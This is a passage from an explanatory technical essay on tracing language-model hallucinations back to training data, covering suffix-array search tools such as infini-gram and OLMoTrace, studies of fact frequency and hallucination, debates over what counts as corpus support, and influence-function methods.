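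| Rank | Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | before cloud computing | 4 |
| 2 | came before cloud computing | 3 |
| 3 | cloud computing | 5 |
| 4 | computing | 6 |
| 5 | computing came before cloud computing | 2 |
| 6 | grid computing came before cloud computing | 1 |

The suffix array is the last column: 4, 3, 5, 6, 2, 1. The software doesn't need to store the suffixes themselves, because it can read each one from the original sentence.

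Each occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. "Computing" begins the suffixes ranked 4 and 5, so it occurs twice. "Cloud control" would belong between ranks 3 and 4, but neither of those suffixes begins with it, so the sentence doesn't contain it. To find the right place, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a list of a trillion entries takes about forty steps.

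In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. Their index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. One large machine took about two days to index RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Counting a phrase of any length in it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The older method stored a count for every phrase in a table. For RedPajama, a table of five-token phrases would fill 28 terabytes, nearly three times as much as the suffix array, and couldn't count longer phrases.

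*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the index much smaller by keeping only every 32nd entry of the array, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the software can work out the missing entries. The index takes up 44% as much space as the text, and one machine could index 46 terabytes in 50 days. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for a short phrase and 25 seconds for one of 1,000 characters. More than half of the 46 terabytes is unfiltered web text from early 2025, so a match there doesn't show that any particular model learned from the page.

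### OLMoTrace

Someone using these indexes still has to choose a phrase to look up, and a chatbot answer of 458 tokens contains more than 100,000 possible phrases. OLMoTrace, the search tool for the OLMo models, chooses the phrases automatically and searches the data from every stage of training. Liu and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Find the longest matches. Starting from each token of the answer, the software finds the longest run of text that occurs word for word in the training data. This takes one lookup, because the best match is always next to the place where the answer's text would belong in the sorted list. The software ignores matches that lie inside longer ones, continue past the end of a sentence, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
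2. Keep the most unusual matches. The software multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten passages that contain each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping matches into a single highlight, and merge passages that come from the same document.
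5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores how well a document's words match those of the question and answer.

The first three steps took about 4.5 seconds on average in a test with 98 conversations.

In one example, OLMo generates the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace highlights those words and lists documents that contain them. A reader can open a document and usually follow a link to the original web page, to see the context and judge whether the source is reliable.

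Liu and colleagues claim only that these matches help users explore where a model *may* have learned a sequence of words. They warn that the documents are neither supporting evidence for the answer nor proof of what caused it. The warning is sensible because many of the matches are off topic. GPT-4o judged the top-ranked document relevant for 63% of the answers.

The highlights can also be misleading. Text without a highlight may still be in the corpus, because the second step discards most of the matches. A highlighted passage may also appear in no document, because the fourth step merges overlapping matches. Suppose OLMo produced the invented title "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", and its corpus contained the two real titles that resemble it. The matches would include "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control", from the paper on grid computing,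 and "Access Control in Cloud Computing". If both survived the second step, the fourth would merge them, and the reader would see the whole invented title highlighted. To check a single title, it is safer to search for all of it with infini-gram.

### How often a fact appears

A corpus index can also show how often something appears, which affects how likely a model is to know it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

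Question difficulty does not seem to explain why models do worse on rare facts. People who could read the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run and hardly changed on those that had few.

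This is good evidence that the documents matter, but it doesn't show that each one contained the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant and found that only 33% had enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had some relevant information, and the remaining 40% mentioned both names but had no information that helped answer the question.

Models have improved a great deal since BLOOM, but rare facts are still a problem. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the many attempts to deal with it.

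### Predicting wrong answers from n-gram counts

Kandpal and colleagues showed that frequency affects accuracy on average. Zhang, Gotti and two colleagues at the Université de Montréal tested the harder question of whether counts can identify individual wrong answers, in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025). They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, and built a suffix array for 1.3 trillion tokens of the models' training corpus. The models answered general-knowledge questions with no source text, from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and questions about a passage they could read, from CoQA.

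For each question, they counted how often its n-grams of one to five tokens appear in the corpus, and did the same for key phrases that GPT-4o picked out. For each answer, they counted how often its single tokens, its pairs of tokens and the whole answer appear there. They averaged the counts and, separately, used them to estimate how predictable each token is, given the tokens just before it.

They compared these counts with the model's log-probability for its answer, which is the average logarithm of the probability it gave each token. A higher value means a more confident answer. In the main results, an answer counts as a hallucination unless it exactly matches a reference answer.

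The question counts had an AUC of about 0.6 on the two general-knowledge sets, only slightly better than guessing, and showed no measurable relationship with correct answers on CoQA. Log-probability did better than any of the counts on all three sets.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether counts add anything to log-probability. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The simplest classifier is a single cut-off on log-probability. A shallow decision tree applies up to three yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether a count is above some value. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of classifier accuracy over five runs for the larger model.

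| Questions | Cut-off on log-probability | Tree, log-probability only | Tree, counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 |

The gain on TriviaQA is smaller than the variation between runs. The gain on NQ-Open looks impressive at 14 percentage points, but there are several reasons to be cautious about it:

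- The tree that used only log-probability did worse than the single cut-off. Compared with the cut-off, the gain is about 8 points.
- Accuracy varied so much between runs that each test set probably had only a few dozen questions.
- The tree in the last column also used the log-probability of the *question*, so the counts may not deserve all the credit.
- With the second kind of count, the tree's accuracy on NQ-Open fell to 0.552.

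Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a looser label, which accepts an answer if its wording overlaps enough with a reference. The larger model's tree again improved on NQ-Open, from 0.501 to 0.610, but the smaller model's tree got worse, from 0.602 to 0.551. They describe the gains as modest, which seems right. The counts probably contain some information about errors, but too little to judge a single answer.

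### Why very common answers were often wrong

Zhang and colleagues found that answers appearing more often in the training data were more likely to be correct, but only up to a point. The most frequent answers were often wrong because, they explain, these were stock phrases and fragments of templates, whereas less common answers tended to be the names of real things.

Some of these weren't answers. When asked when the Tower of London was finished, the model printed only "Q:", the label that introduces each question in its prompt. The label is common in web text, and the model can produce it with fairly high confidence, so log-probability doesn't reliably catch the error. One of the decision trees put 57 wrong answers from NQ-Open into a single branch because their count scores fell within a narrow range. All three examples Zhang and colleagues show from that branch are "Q:". If outputs like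 this explain much of the gain on NQ-Open, the counts were mainly detecting a formatting failure that any reader would notice.

Counting how often an answer appears in the corpus also ignores the question. "Sydney" appears far more often in English text than "Canberra", but it is the wrong answer to a question about the capital of Australia. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes that such errors occur because a model choosing between two candidates tends to favour the one that appeared more often in its pretraining data, even when the prompt supports the other. Under this theory, the wrong answer's high count is part of the reason the model gives it.

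CoQA was an exception because its answers were more likely to be correct when they appeared often in the corpus. But this relationship was noticeably weaker with the looser correctness label. Short answers are more common in any corpus and easier to match exactly, so the exact-match label may have produced some of the effect.

Like the labels used to test other detectors, this one depends on wording and doesn't record whether an answer is grounded. The models are small and date from 2023, so the results may not apply to current ones. Zhang and colleagues left the book portion of RedPajama out of their index because of copyright restrictions. They say it is a small part of the corpus, but a phrase with a count of zero might appear in one of those books.

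### Text that says the same thing in other words

The most serious limitation of every tool that looks for exact strings is that it misses paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues found that 21% of the four-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, and 44% of the five-token ones, appear nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens they searched. Many of the missing sequences are ordinary phrases, such as "completion of tower of london". The corpus almost certainly contains the date of the tower's completion in other words. A sentence written by a model can likewise be missing from the corpus even if many documents support it.

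*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds both exact matches and phrases with similar words, usually in under 0.3 seconds on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. A search for "Olympics gold medalist", which appears 838 times in that corpus, also finds "olympic gold medalist", which appears 95,816 times. An exact search would miss more than 99% of these combined occurrences.

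But similar wording can have a different meaning. The tool rates "olympics silver medalist" as closer to the original phrase than "olympic gold medallist", which would be a serious mistake for someone checking who won gold. It also compares phrases word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

Yoneda and colleagues used both kinds of search to look for 2,564 test questions in the corpus. Exact search flagged 338 of them. Flexible search flagged 36 more, and the researchers confirmed 29 of those by hand. That is a small improvement, but websites often copy test questions word for word. The difference would probably be larger for claims that a model puts in its own words.

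Another method looks only for the names, regardless of how a document phrases the relationship between them. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts pairs of names from each sentence a model writes and checks whether both names appear within 1,000 tokens of each other anywhere in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. If they never do, the software fetches passages from Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. OLMo 2 7B answered 32.7% of a set of multi-step questions correctly with this check and 27.6% without it.

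So a count of zero is a useful sign that a claim needs checking. But these figures measure the final answers, after the model has had help from Wikipedia, and don't show how often a count of zero meant the model had made something up. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the method can raise false alarms, for example if the model writes "NYC" and the documents have "New York City". *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that infini-gram can't count pairs more than 1,000 tokens apart and only estimates the count if either term appears more than 500,000 times.

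A positive count is weaker evidence than a count of zero, because two terms can appear together for an unrelated reason. For example, "Austen" and "1797" appear together in accounts of the publisher who rejected her manuscript.

### What access to the corpus adds

Searching the corpus avoids mismatches between the web and the training data because it covers the text the model learned from. Access is most useful for fixed wording, such as a paper title. If a search of OLMo's full training data found no trace of the cloud-computing title, it would rule out the model having copied the title from there, which a web search cannot do. The search could still miss small variations, such as a missing hyphen.

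Researchers can also use an open corpus to study closed models. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that facts common in one were usually common in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's corpus to decide when GPT-5-chat should look something up, and its accuracy on multi-step questions was 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative they tried. This works because developers collect much of the same web text. An open corpus is much less help with an obscure title, which could easily be in one corpus and missing from another.

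Even with the right corpus, an exact search can find only the wordings someone thinks to try. It will miss a fact that appears only in another language, or one that a reader would have to piece together from two documents. It also can't find a fact that the model derived but no document states, as might be the case with the fact that 7411 is prime.

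## When a match in the corpus counts as support

When a search of the training data finds matching text, someone still has to decide whether that text supports the model's claim. Ravichander and colleagues faced this problem when they took false statements from the answers they had collected for HALoGEN and looked for their origins in large text corpora. They sorted the errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
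- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the training data, or the model took a fact out of context.
- Type C: neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one was there, and the model overgeneralised.

An error can be both Type A and Type B, because a corpus can contain both true and false claims about the same thing. For example, a corpus might include accurate news articles about Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place it in Kenya. If a model answered "Kenya", the corpus would contain both the correct answer (Type A) and a source for the wrong one (Type B), so the error would be grounded. An error that is only Type A is fabricated, even though the corpus contains the right answer.

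Theory predicts Type A errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that a model would make errors after pretraining even if its training data contained none. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Invented packages that exist somewhere

Ravichander and colleagues report their clearest figures for software packages, the ready-made code that a program imports. They asked models to write Python programs and counted an imported package as hallucinated if neither the Python Package Index nor Python's official documentation listed it. They then searched a corpus for each hallucinated name.

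| Model | Corpus searched | Hallucinated packages | Found in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 73 | 28 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 53 | 23 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 58 | 26 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 61 | 31 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 38 | 16 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 25 | 13 (52%) |

Only the first row comes from a search of the model's own training data, because only OLMo's developer had disclosed it. The other rows use an open corpus as a proxy for the training data. C4 is a filtered collection of web pages that Meta used for the first Llama model, and OpenWebText is a public imitation of the training data for GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model.

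The match rates based on proxies are probably too low. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times the size of C4. If C4 was part of that data, the rest can only add matches. C4 is also a poor place to look for code, since its creators removed every page containing a curly bracket to exclude programs. The 72% for Llama 3 70B may therefore understate how many of the names were in its training data, though the figure is imprecise because it is based on only 29 packages.

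A more serious problem is what the matches mean. Ravichander and colleagues read matching documents for five packages from each model and found several ways in which a real name can mislead:

- It belongs to a local module, a file inside somebody's own project that nobody else can install.
- The package exists, but the index lists it under another name.
- The package is deprecated, meaning that its developers have abandoned or replaced it.
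- It is a class or function inside another package.
- It comes from a program in a language other than Python.

They count all of these as Type B, but the documents support different claims. For the hallucinated name `my_class`, a document containing "import my_class" shows that someone had a file with that name, but gives no reason to think a reader can install it. A deprecated package was once a correct answer, so a document that names it supported the claim when its author wrote it.

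Another hallucinated name, `rest_framework`, is actually the correct name to import for Django REST framework, a popular package that the index lists as `djangorestframework`. A program that imports `rest_framework` will run if the user has installed the package.

Cases like this may explain why the match rate rises for the better Llama models. The number of hallucinated names *not* found in C4 falls from 30 for Llama 2 7B to 8 for Llama 3 70B, while the number found falls only from 23 to 21. The newer model seems to have invented fewer names, leaving mostly names that exist somewhere but fail the check.

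### Senators and impossible meetings

For two other tasks, Ravichander and colleagues checked the corpus for facts instead of single names. In one, they asked models whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. They chose only combinations for which the answer was no, so a model that named a senator was wrong about that person's education. C4 often contained the senator's correct college, so the Llama models' errors were mainly Type A.

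In the other task, Ravichander and colleagues asked about famous meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. OLMo described a meeting in 84% of cases, Llama 2 13B in 27% and Llama 3 8B in 8%. The researchers took 100 of these invented meetings from each model and found that the two names rarely appeared together in any document. Few of the errors were therefore Type B.

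These results suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different origins, as Ravichander and colleagues conclude. But they used a different test for Type B in each task:

| Task | An error is Type B if |
|---|---|
| Packages | the name appears in the corpus |
| Meetings | both people's names appear in one document |
| Senators | the senator and the wrong college appear together, and a sample of ten such documents supports the false claim |

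The test for packages is the easiest to pass, and packages have the most Type B errors. If Ravichander and colleagues had applied the stricter senator test to packages and asked whether a document presents `my_class` as something to install, many of the matches would have failed. The result for meetings is more convincing because they found very little support even though that test is also loose. Two names can appear in the same document for many reasons, including a list of famous Europeans, so the test should overstate support.

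Finding a claim's words in a corpus is much easier than finding a document that supports the claim. When models in the study rewrote texts in simpler language, 65% of the hallucinated terms that could be checked appeared somewhere in the pretraining data. For about twenty facts that OLMo had added to its summaries, Ravichander and colleagues searched ten relevant documents per fact and found no evidence. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

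### Documents that contradict each other

Bang and colleagues count a claim as supported if any text in the corpus supports it, so one conspiracy website would be enough to ground the claim that Obama was born in Kenya. An alternative is to count only the answer that most documents give. That works for the Obama claim, but it gives no result when the documents are evenly divided, and it would make a widespread myth the only supported answer.

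Another possibility is that training itself resolves the conflict, because models learn the true version more readily. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total probability of all the wrong solutions)

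where the wrong solutions are all those that his software could have generated for the problem. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would have a share of 50%.

When the errors were random, the share was 59.0% for a model with 86 million weights, so the model slightly favored the truth. When one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, the share was 43.5% to 48.8% across four model sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, and concludes that the models had no preference for the truth.

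These models are tiny, and they did favor the truth over another kind of false rule, so consistency may not be the whole explanation. But the result makes sense, because random errors have no pattern to learn, whereas a falsehood that everyone repeats in the same way, like the myth about brains, is as easy to learn as a fact. Training therefore does not reliably settle which side of a contradiction the corpus supports. Both solutions to each problem were in the training data exactly once, so both are grounded whichever one a model prefers.

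When documents in the corpus contradict each other, the model's answer is unlikely to mention it. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models received texts containing two contradictory answers to a question. With about 1,000 words of text, the models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but when the researchers removed that instruction, the models still didn't mention most contradictions. Models that seldom report a conflict between passages in the prompt are unlikely to report one between documents that appeared only in their training data.

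### Fiction and satire

A sentence in the corpus doesn't support a model's statement if its author never meant it as a claim about the world. Suppose a satirical website reports that a town council has voted to abolish Mondays, and a model trained on that report later tells a user that the town has no Mondays.

Agrawal and colleagues require that the myth about brains be "assumed to be a true statement". This condition would exclude the satirical article, but it isn't clear who has to do the assuming. The article's author knew the story was false, some readers may have believed it, and another website may have copied it as news. The copy would satisfy the condition and the original would not, even if their text was identical.

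Someone reading the original website can usually tell that an article is satire from the site's name, its other headlines or a note at the bottom of the page. Developers often strip such material from pages before training, so someone who finds the article in the corpus may have to recognise the satire from the text alone.

Novels are even harder to judge, because they mix invention with fact. A detective story might correctly describe the route of a London bus and put an imaginary murderer on board. If no other document in the corpus describes the route, it seems too strict to say that a model that repeats it made it up, but the story alone gives no reason to trust the route more than the murder.

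Ravichander and colleagues' Type B covers such cases in principle, since it includes facts taken out of context. However, it groups them with plain falsehoods, and the paper gives no figures for fiction or satire. Someone choosing what to remove from a corpus would want to separate the two, to remove false medical advice without also removing novels, which are good training documents.

### Claims that follow from two documents

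Suppose one document names an observatory as a scientist's employer, and another gives the observatory's location as Chile. Together, they provide a kind of support for a model's claim that the scientist worked in Chile, although no document contains that claim. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for facts as the models had stated them, and that the corpus could contain the same facts implicitly.

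Inference was allowed in one case. An error about an impossible meeting counts as Type A if the corpus gives both people's dates of birth and death. No document has to state that Nietzsche and Watt never met, because Watt died in 1819 and Nietzsche was born in 1844. This is sensible, but it means that the correct fact could count as present by inference, while the false one needed a document with both names.

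If two documents together can support a claim, we need to decide how many documents we can combine and how long the reasoning can be. A corpus that contains the basic rules of arithmetic implies that 7411 is prime, along with every other arithmetical truth that follows from those rules. But few people would say that an arithmetic textbook supports a theorem nobody has proved yet.

A rule that counts everything a corpus implies as support is useless if the corpus contradicts itself, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. A corpus that places Obama's birth in both Hawaii and Kenya, and also makes clear that he had only one birthplace, would imply every claim, including that the invented cloud-computing paper exists. Any workable rule has to limit the inference, for example to one obvious step from two documents that agree with each other.

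Even checking whether a claim follows from two documents together would be hard. OLMo 2's pretraining data contains about 3.1 billion documents, which makes roughly 4.7 billion billion pairs. A search can narrow these down to documents that mention the scientist or the observatory, but the person searching has to guess which intermediate fact connects them. So a reader can show that a claim follows from two documents by finding them, but can seldom rule out such a pair.

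### Titles that almost match

Paper titles avoid most of these problems because a title is either in the corpus or not, but near matches are harder to classify. Agrawal and colleagues list as a limitation that some titles do not quite fit either of their two labels, such as a title that is part of a longer real title or contains a shorter one.

Hallucinated titles often resemble real ones. In random samples of 30 hallucinated titles per model, Agrawal and colleagues found a similar real title for 18 of ChatGPT's and 13 of GPT-4's.

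Before the four computer scientists checked Bing's labels, they agreed on how to treat four examples:

| Generated title | Closest real title | Agreed label |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of Computation: Design and Practise | Theory of Computation | Hallucinated |
| Cryptography through quantum lenses | Cryptography through quantum lenses: an insightful parody | Hallucinated |
| Cryptography through quantum lenses: insightful parody | Cryptography through quantum lenses: an insightful parody | Grounded |
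| Effective Classification using Negative Mining (ECNM) | ECNM: Effective Classification with Negative Mining | Grounded |

In the examples, a missing "an", a changed preposition or an abbreviation in the wrong place counts as forgivable human error, but a missing or invented subtitle does not.

The second label is debatable. People often leave out subtitles when they cite books, so the shortened title looks like one a person would write. If a model learned the full title and dropped the last part, it would be odd to call the rest fabricated. The first example is different because "Design and Practise" has no source in the real title. One could say that the model reproduced the title of a real book and added a made-up subtitle, so that part of the title is grounded and part is fabricated.

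An exact-string search classifies these cases differently. It matches a shortened title, which appears inside the full one, but finds no match for a title with an invented ending, even if everything before the colon is real. Three of the 30 ChatGPT titles that Bing labelled grounded are shortened, such as "An Introduction to Topology and its Applications", whose real version adds "A new approach". By the standard of the second example, the annotators should have labelled this title hallucinated. At least six of the 30 labelled hallucinated are complete real titles with something added, including "Introduction to Logic: Abstraction in Contemporary Logic".

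Two real titles together contain every phrase in the invented cloud-computing title, so all of the phrases may have been in the training data. But the model claimed that a paper with this title exists, and neither real paper is evidence for that. The annotators' rule gives a clear and sensible answer here, since nobody would produce the invented title by miscopying either of the real ones.

### Text the model wrote itself

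In all these cases, the text in the corpus existed before the model did. But during post-training, a model can also learn from text it has just written. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies what happens when that text contains something false.

They used a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several attempts at each question, each with some reasoning and a final answer. Software rewards the attempts with correct final answers, and the training update makes the whole of each rewarded attempt more likely. In their illustration, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest", but its reasoning places the mountain in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres. The reward reinforces these false statements along with the correct answer.

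Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, with up to 30 billion weights, on questions about a set of books and articles (QuALITY) and on general trivia (TriviaQA). They turned false statements from rewarded attempts into multiple-choice questions, each with the model's falsehood as one of four options, and compared how often the model chose that falsehood before and after the update. As a control, they did the same with falsehoods the models produced on questions outside the training set.

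| Source of the false statement | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded attempts | +5.66 points | +4.01 points |
| Questions never used in training | +0.47 points | −0.13 points |

The overall averages were 4.83 and 0.17 points. The models learned falsehoods they later retracted in the same piece of reasoning almost exactly as strongly as those they did not retract. They also became less likely to choose "None of the above" when it was an option, by about 7 points on average. The effect lasted through a second round of training on the same questions.

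The multiple-choice test has an important weakness, which Atmakuru and Goyal partly acknowledge. A model that chooses a false statement from a list might not produce it without the list, and usually all four options were false. In a sample of 200 trivia questions, only 39 included the true answer as an option. On those 39, the models chose the truth 27 times before training and 15 times after it, and they chose the falsehood 8 times before and 14 times after. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the falsehoods were displacing correct answers.

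The control is also imperfect because the models never trained on its questions, so some of the gain may come from training on a question at all rather than from the particular false statement. But the probability of the reinforced falsehoods rose sharply right after the update, which fits Atmakuru and Goyal's explanation.

If training data includes all the text a model learned from, it includes text the model itself wrote during training. When a model fabricates the claim that Everest is in Arizona and is then trained on it, the claim becomes grounded, even though its only source is the fabrication. Calling the claim supported seems perverse, because the model could then ground anything by writing it down and training on it.

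A rule excluding text that a model wrote itself would leave out information a developer needs to explain the error, because the model learned the false statement from training text, much as it might have learned the myth about brains from a website. The rule would also have to cover text by an earlier version of the model, by a different model, or by a person who copied a chatbot's invented reference into a paper.

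Self-generated text also limits what we can learn from an open corpus. In this experiment, a single model made eight attempts at each of more than 3,400 questions, or over 27,000 attempts in one round. A developer who publishes the questions may not publish the attempts, so a search of the released data could miss the text from which a model learned its error.

### Grading support, or fixing it by rule

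Support could be treated as a matter of degree, so that not every case has to be labeled "grounded" or "fabricated". Zhang and colleagues treated exposure to training text this way when they counted how often n-grams occur in the corpus. For titles, a simple grade would be the longest run of words shared with a real title, as a share of the generated title. Another would be the number of distinct words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together.

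The table applies both grades to the annotators' four examples and to the invented cloud-computing title, which it compares with "Access Control in Cloud Computing". A hyphenated word counts as one word.

| Generated title | Label | Longest shared run | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography through quantum lenses | Hallucinated | 100% | 57% |
| Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing | Hallucinated | 71% | 71% |
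| Theory of Computation: Design and Practise | Hallucinated | 50% | 50% |
| Cryptography through quantum lenses: insightful parody | Grounded | 67% | 86% |
| Effective Classification using Negative Mining (ECNM) | Grounded | 33% | 71% |

Two hallucinated titles score higher than both grounded ones on the first grade. The second grade does better, but the invented cloud-computing title still scores the same as a title the annotators accepted, so no cut-off on either grade reproduces the annotators' labels. A more elaborate grade might, but only because its designer had already decided which titles should score highly.

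Grades show which cases are close and let a reader choose a stricter or looser standard. But a grade measures similarity between texts, so it cannot distinguish all the hard cases above. A satirical article may contain the model's claim word for word, and so may the model's own earlier attempt.

With a clear rule for what counts as support, different people can reach the same label. After agreeing on their four examples, the computer scientists labelled GPT-4's titles with almost perfect consistency, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.96 and 1 for every pair. A clear rule also allows a fair comparison between models if it is applied to both.

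The hallucination rate for the same model output depends partly on the rule for counting a match. Rejecting the partial and loose matches would raise ChatGPT's rate from about 60% to 65%, while accepting real titles with invented endings would lower it to about 48%. These estimates come from samples of only 30 titles each, but the gap between 48% and 65% is larger than the one between ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the original results.

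A search of the training corpus can establish that a string occurs, how often, and in which documents. Rules about subtitles, satire or the number of permitted inferences define which of these facts we count as support, but they add no facts about the corpus.

The best rule for what counts as support depends on its purpose. Someone compiling a bibliography can reasonably accept a missing subtitle, because the reader will still find the book. A developer tracing an error should count the satirical article and the model's own attempts, since removing either from the corpus might help. A researcher measuring how often models make things up should probably count neither.

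Agrawal and colleagues remark that the answer may be unclear even with the training data. They are right about these cases, for two different reasons. When a claim follows from several documents, the reader may be unable to find them all. With a shortened title or a satirical article, the reader can find the relevant text and still not know how to classify the claim, and more searching will not help.

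## Whether the supporting text produced the claim

A training document may clearly support a claim without being the reason the model made it. Suppose a corpus contains the real title "Access Control in Cloud Computing" only once, in the bibliography of a student's thesis. A model trained on that corpus lists the title when someone asks for papers on the subject. The developer then deletes the entry, retrains the model from scratch and asks the same question, and the new model gives the same title.

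The second model made a lucky guess, because its corpus never mentions the paper. The first model's answer is harder to classify, because its corpus contains the title but the model would have given the same answer without it.

One can argue that the first answer is grounded because support is a relation between a claim and a text. Anyone with the corpus can check it by reading, without knowing what happened during training. Requiring the text to have produced the claim also seems to give absurd results for well-known facts. Thousands of documents name Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, so deleting any one of them would not change the model's answer, and we would have to say that none of them grounds the claim.

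A correct title can be called a lucky guess if the model would have produced it without the bibliography entry in its training data. The argument is that such a title gives readers little reason to trust the next one. On this view, the entry only happens to confirm the title, as a web page might confirm a guess.

We can answer the objection about Austen by deleting all the supporting documents at once. If the model then stopped naming her, the documents together taught it the fact, even though it didn't need any particular one. The cloud-computing title had only one supporting document, and deleting it changed nothing. So the corpus supports the title, but the model seems to have guessed it. The label "grounded" describes only the corpus, not how the model arrived at its answer.

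### Measuring influence by retraining

Researchers call the effect of removing a training example its influence. For a document *d* and a claim *c*,

influence = loss on c after training without d − loss on c after training with d

A positive value means the document made the claim more likely. If the bibliography entry raised the title's probability from 0.28 to 0.30, its influence would be about 0.07. If the entry raised it from 0.01 to 0.30, its influence would be 3.4, and we could fairly say that the model learned the title from that entry.

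Measuring this directly takes one extra training run per document, or about 3.1 billion runs for OLMo 2's pretraining data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls such retraining "typically computationally infeasible". Even limited checks take a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence to study how models learn grammar, retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on one GPU.

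Retraining also gives noisy results. Training starts from random weights and usually processes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the measured effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to this randomness. The effect also shrinks as the training set grows (*Toward Efficient Influence Function*, 2025). For one page among billions, a researcher might need many runs to distinguish the effect from chance.

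### Estimating influence from gradients

In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted a method from statistics that estimates influence without retraining. It uses the same calculation as training does, which finds how each weight should change to make a text more likely:

1. Calculate these changes for the claim. The result is a list with one number per weight, called a gradient.
2. Calculate the same list for a training document.
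3. Multiply the two lists weight by weight and add up the products.

Suppose a model had only two weights and the list for the claim was (3, 1). A document with the list (2, 1) would score 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so training on it would make the claim more likely. A document with the list (−1, 2) would score −1, so training on it would make the claim slightly less likely.

The full formula includes a correction for the rest of the training data:

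influence ≈ ∇loss(c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(d)

Here ∇loss is a gradient, and *H*, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse scales down changes that would sharply raise the loss on the other documents. For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler.

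The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would lower the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the usual fixes change what the formula measures, and that estimates for single examples can miss the effect of a whole group. The group's effect is the one that matters for a fact as common as Austen's authorship.

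None of this helps a reader who lacks the training data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what outsiders can do when a developer withholds the model. Outsiders who know the model's general architecture can train a substitute on the same data and get similar influence scores. But in all of the study's scenarios, outsiders have the training data, since without it there are no documents to score.

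### Tracing facts to passages

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built FTRACE, the first benchmark for tracing a model's factual claims to the training text that produced them. To get facts whose source they knew, they looked for facts that the model mT5 could not state, trained it further on Wikipedia sentences stating them, and kept the facts it then got right. Each tracing method had to pick those sentences out from among a few hundred decoys.

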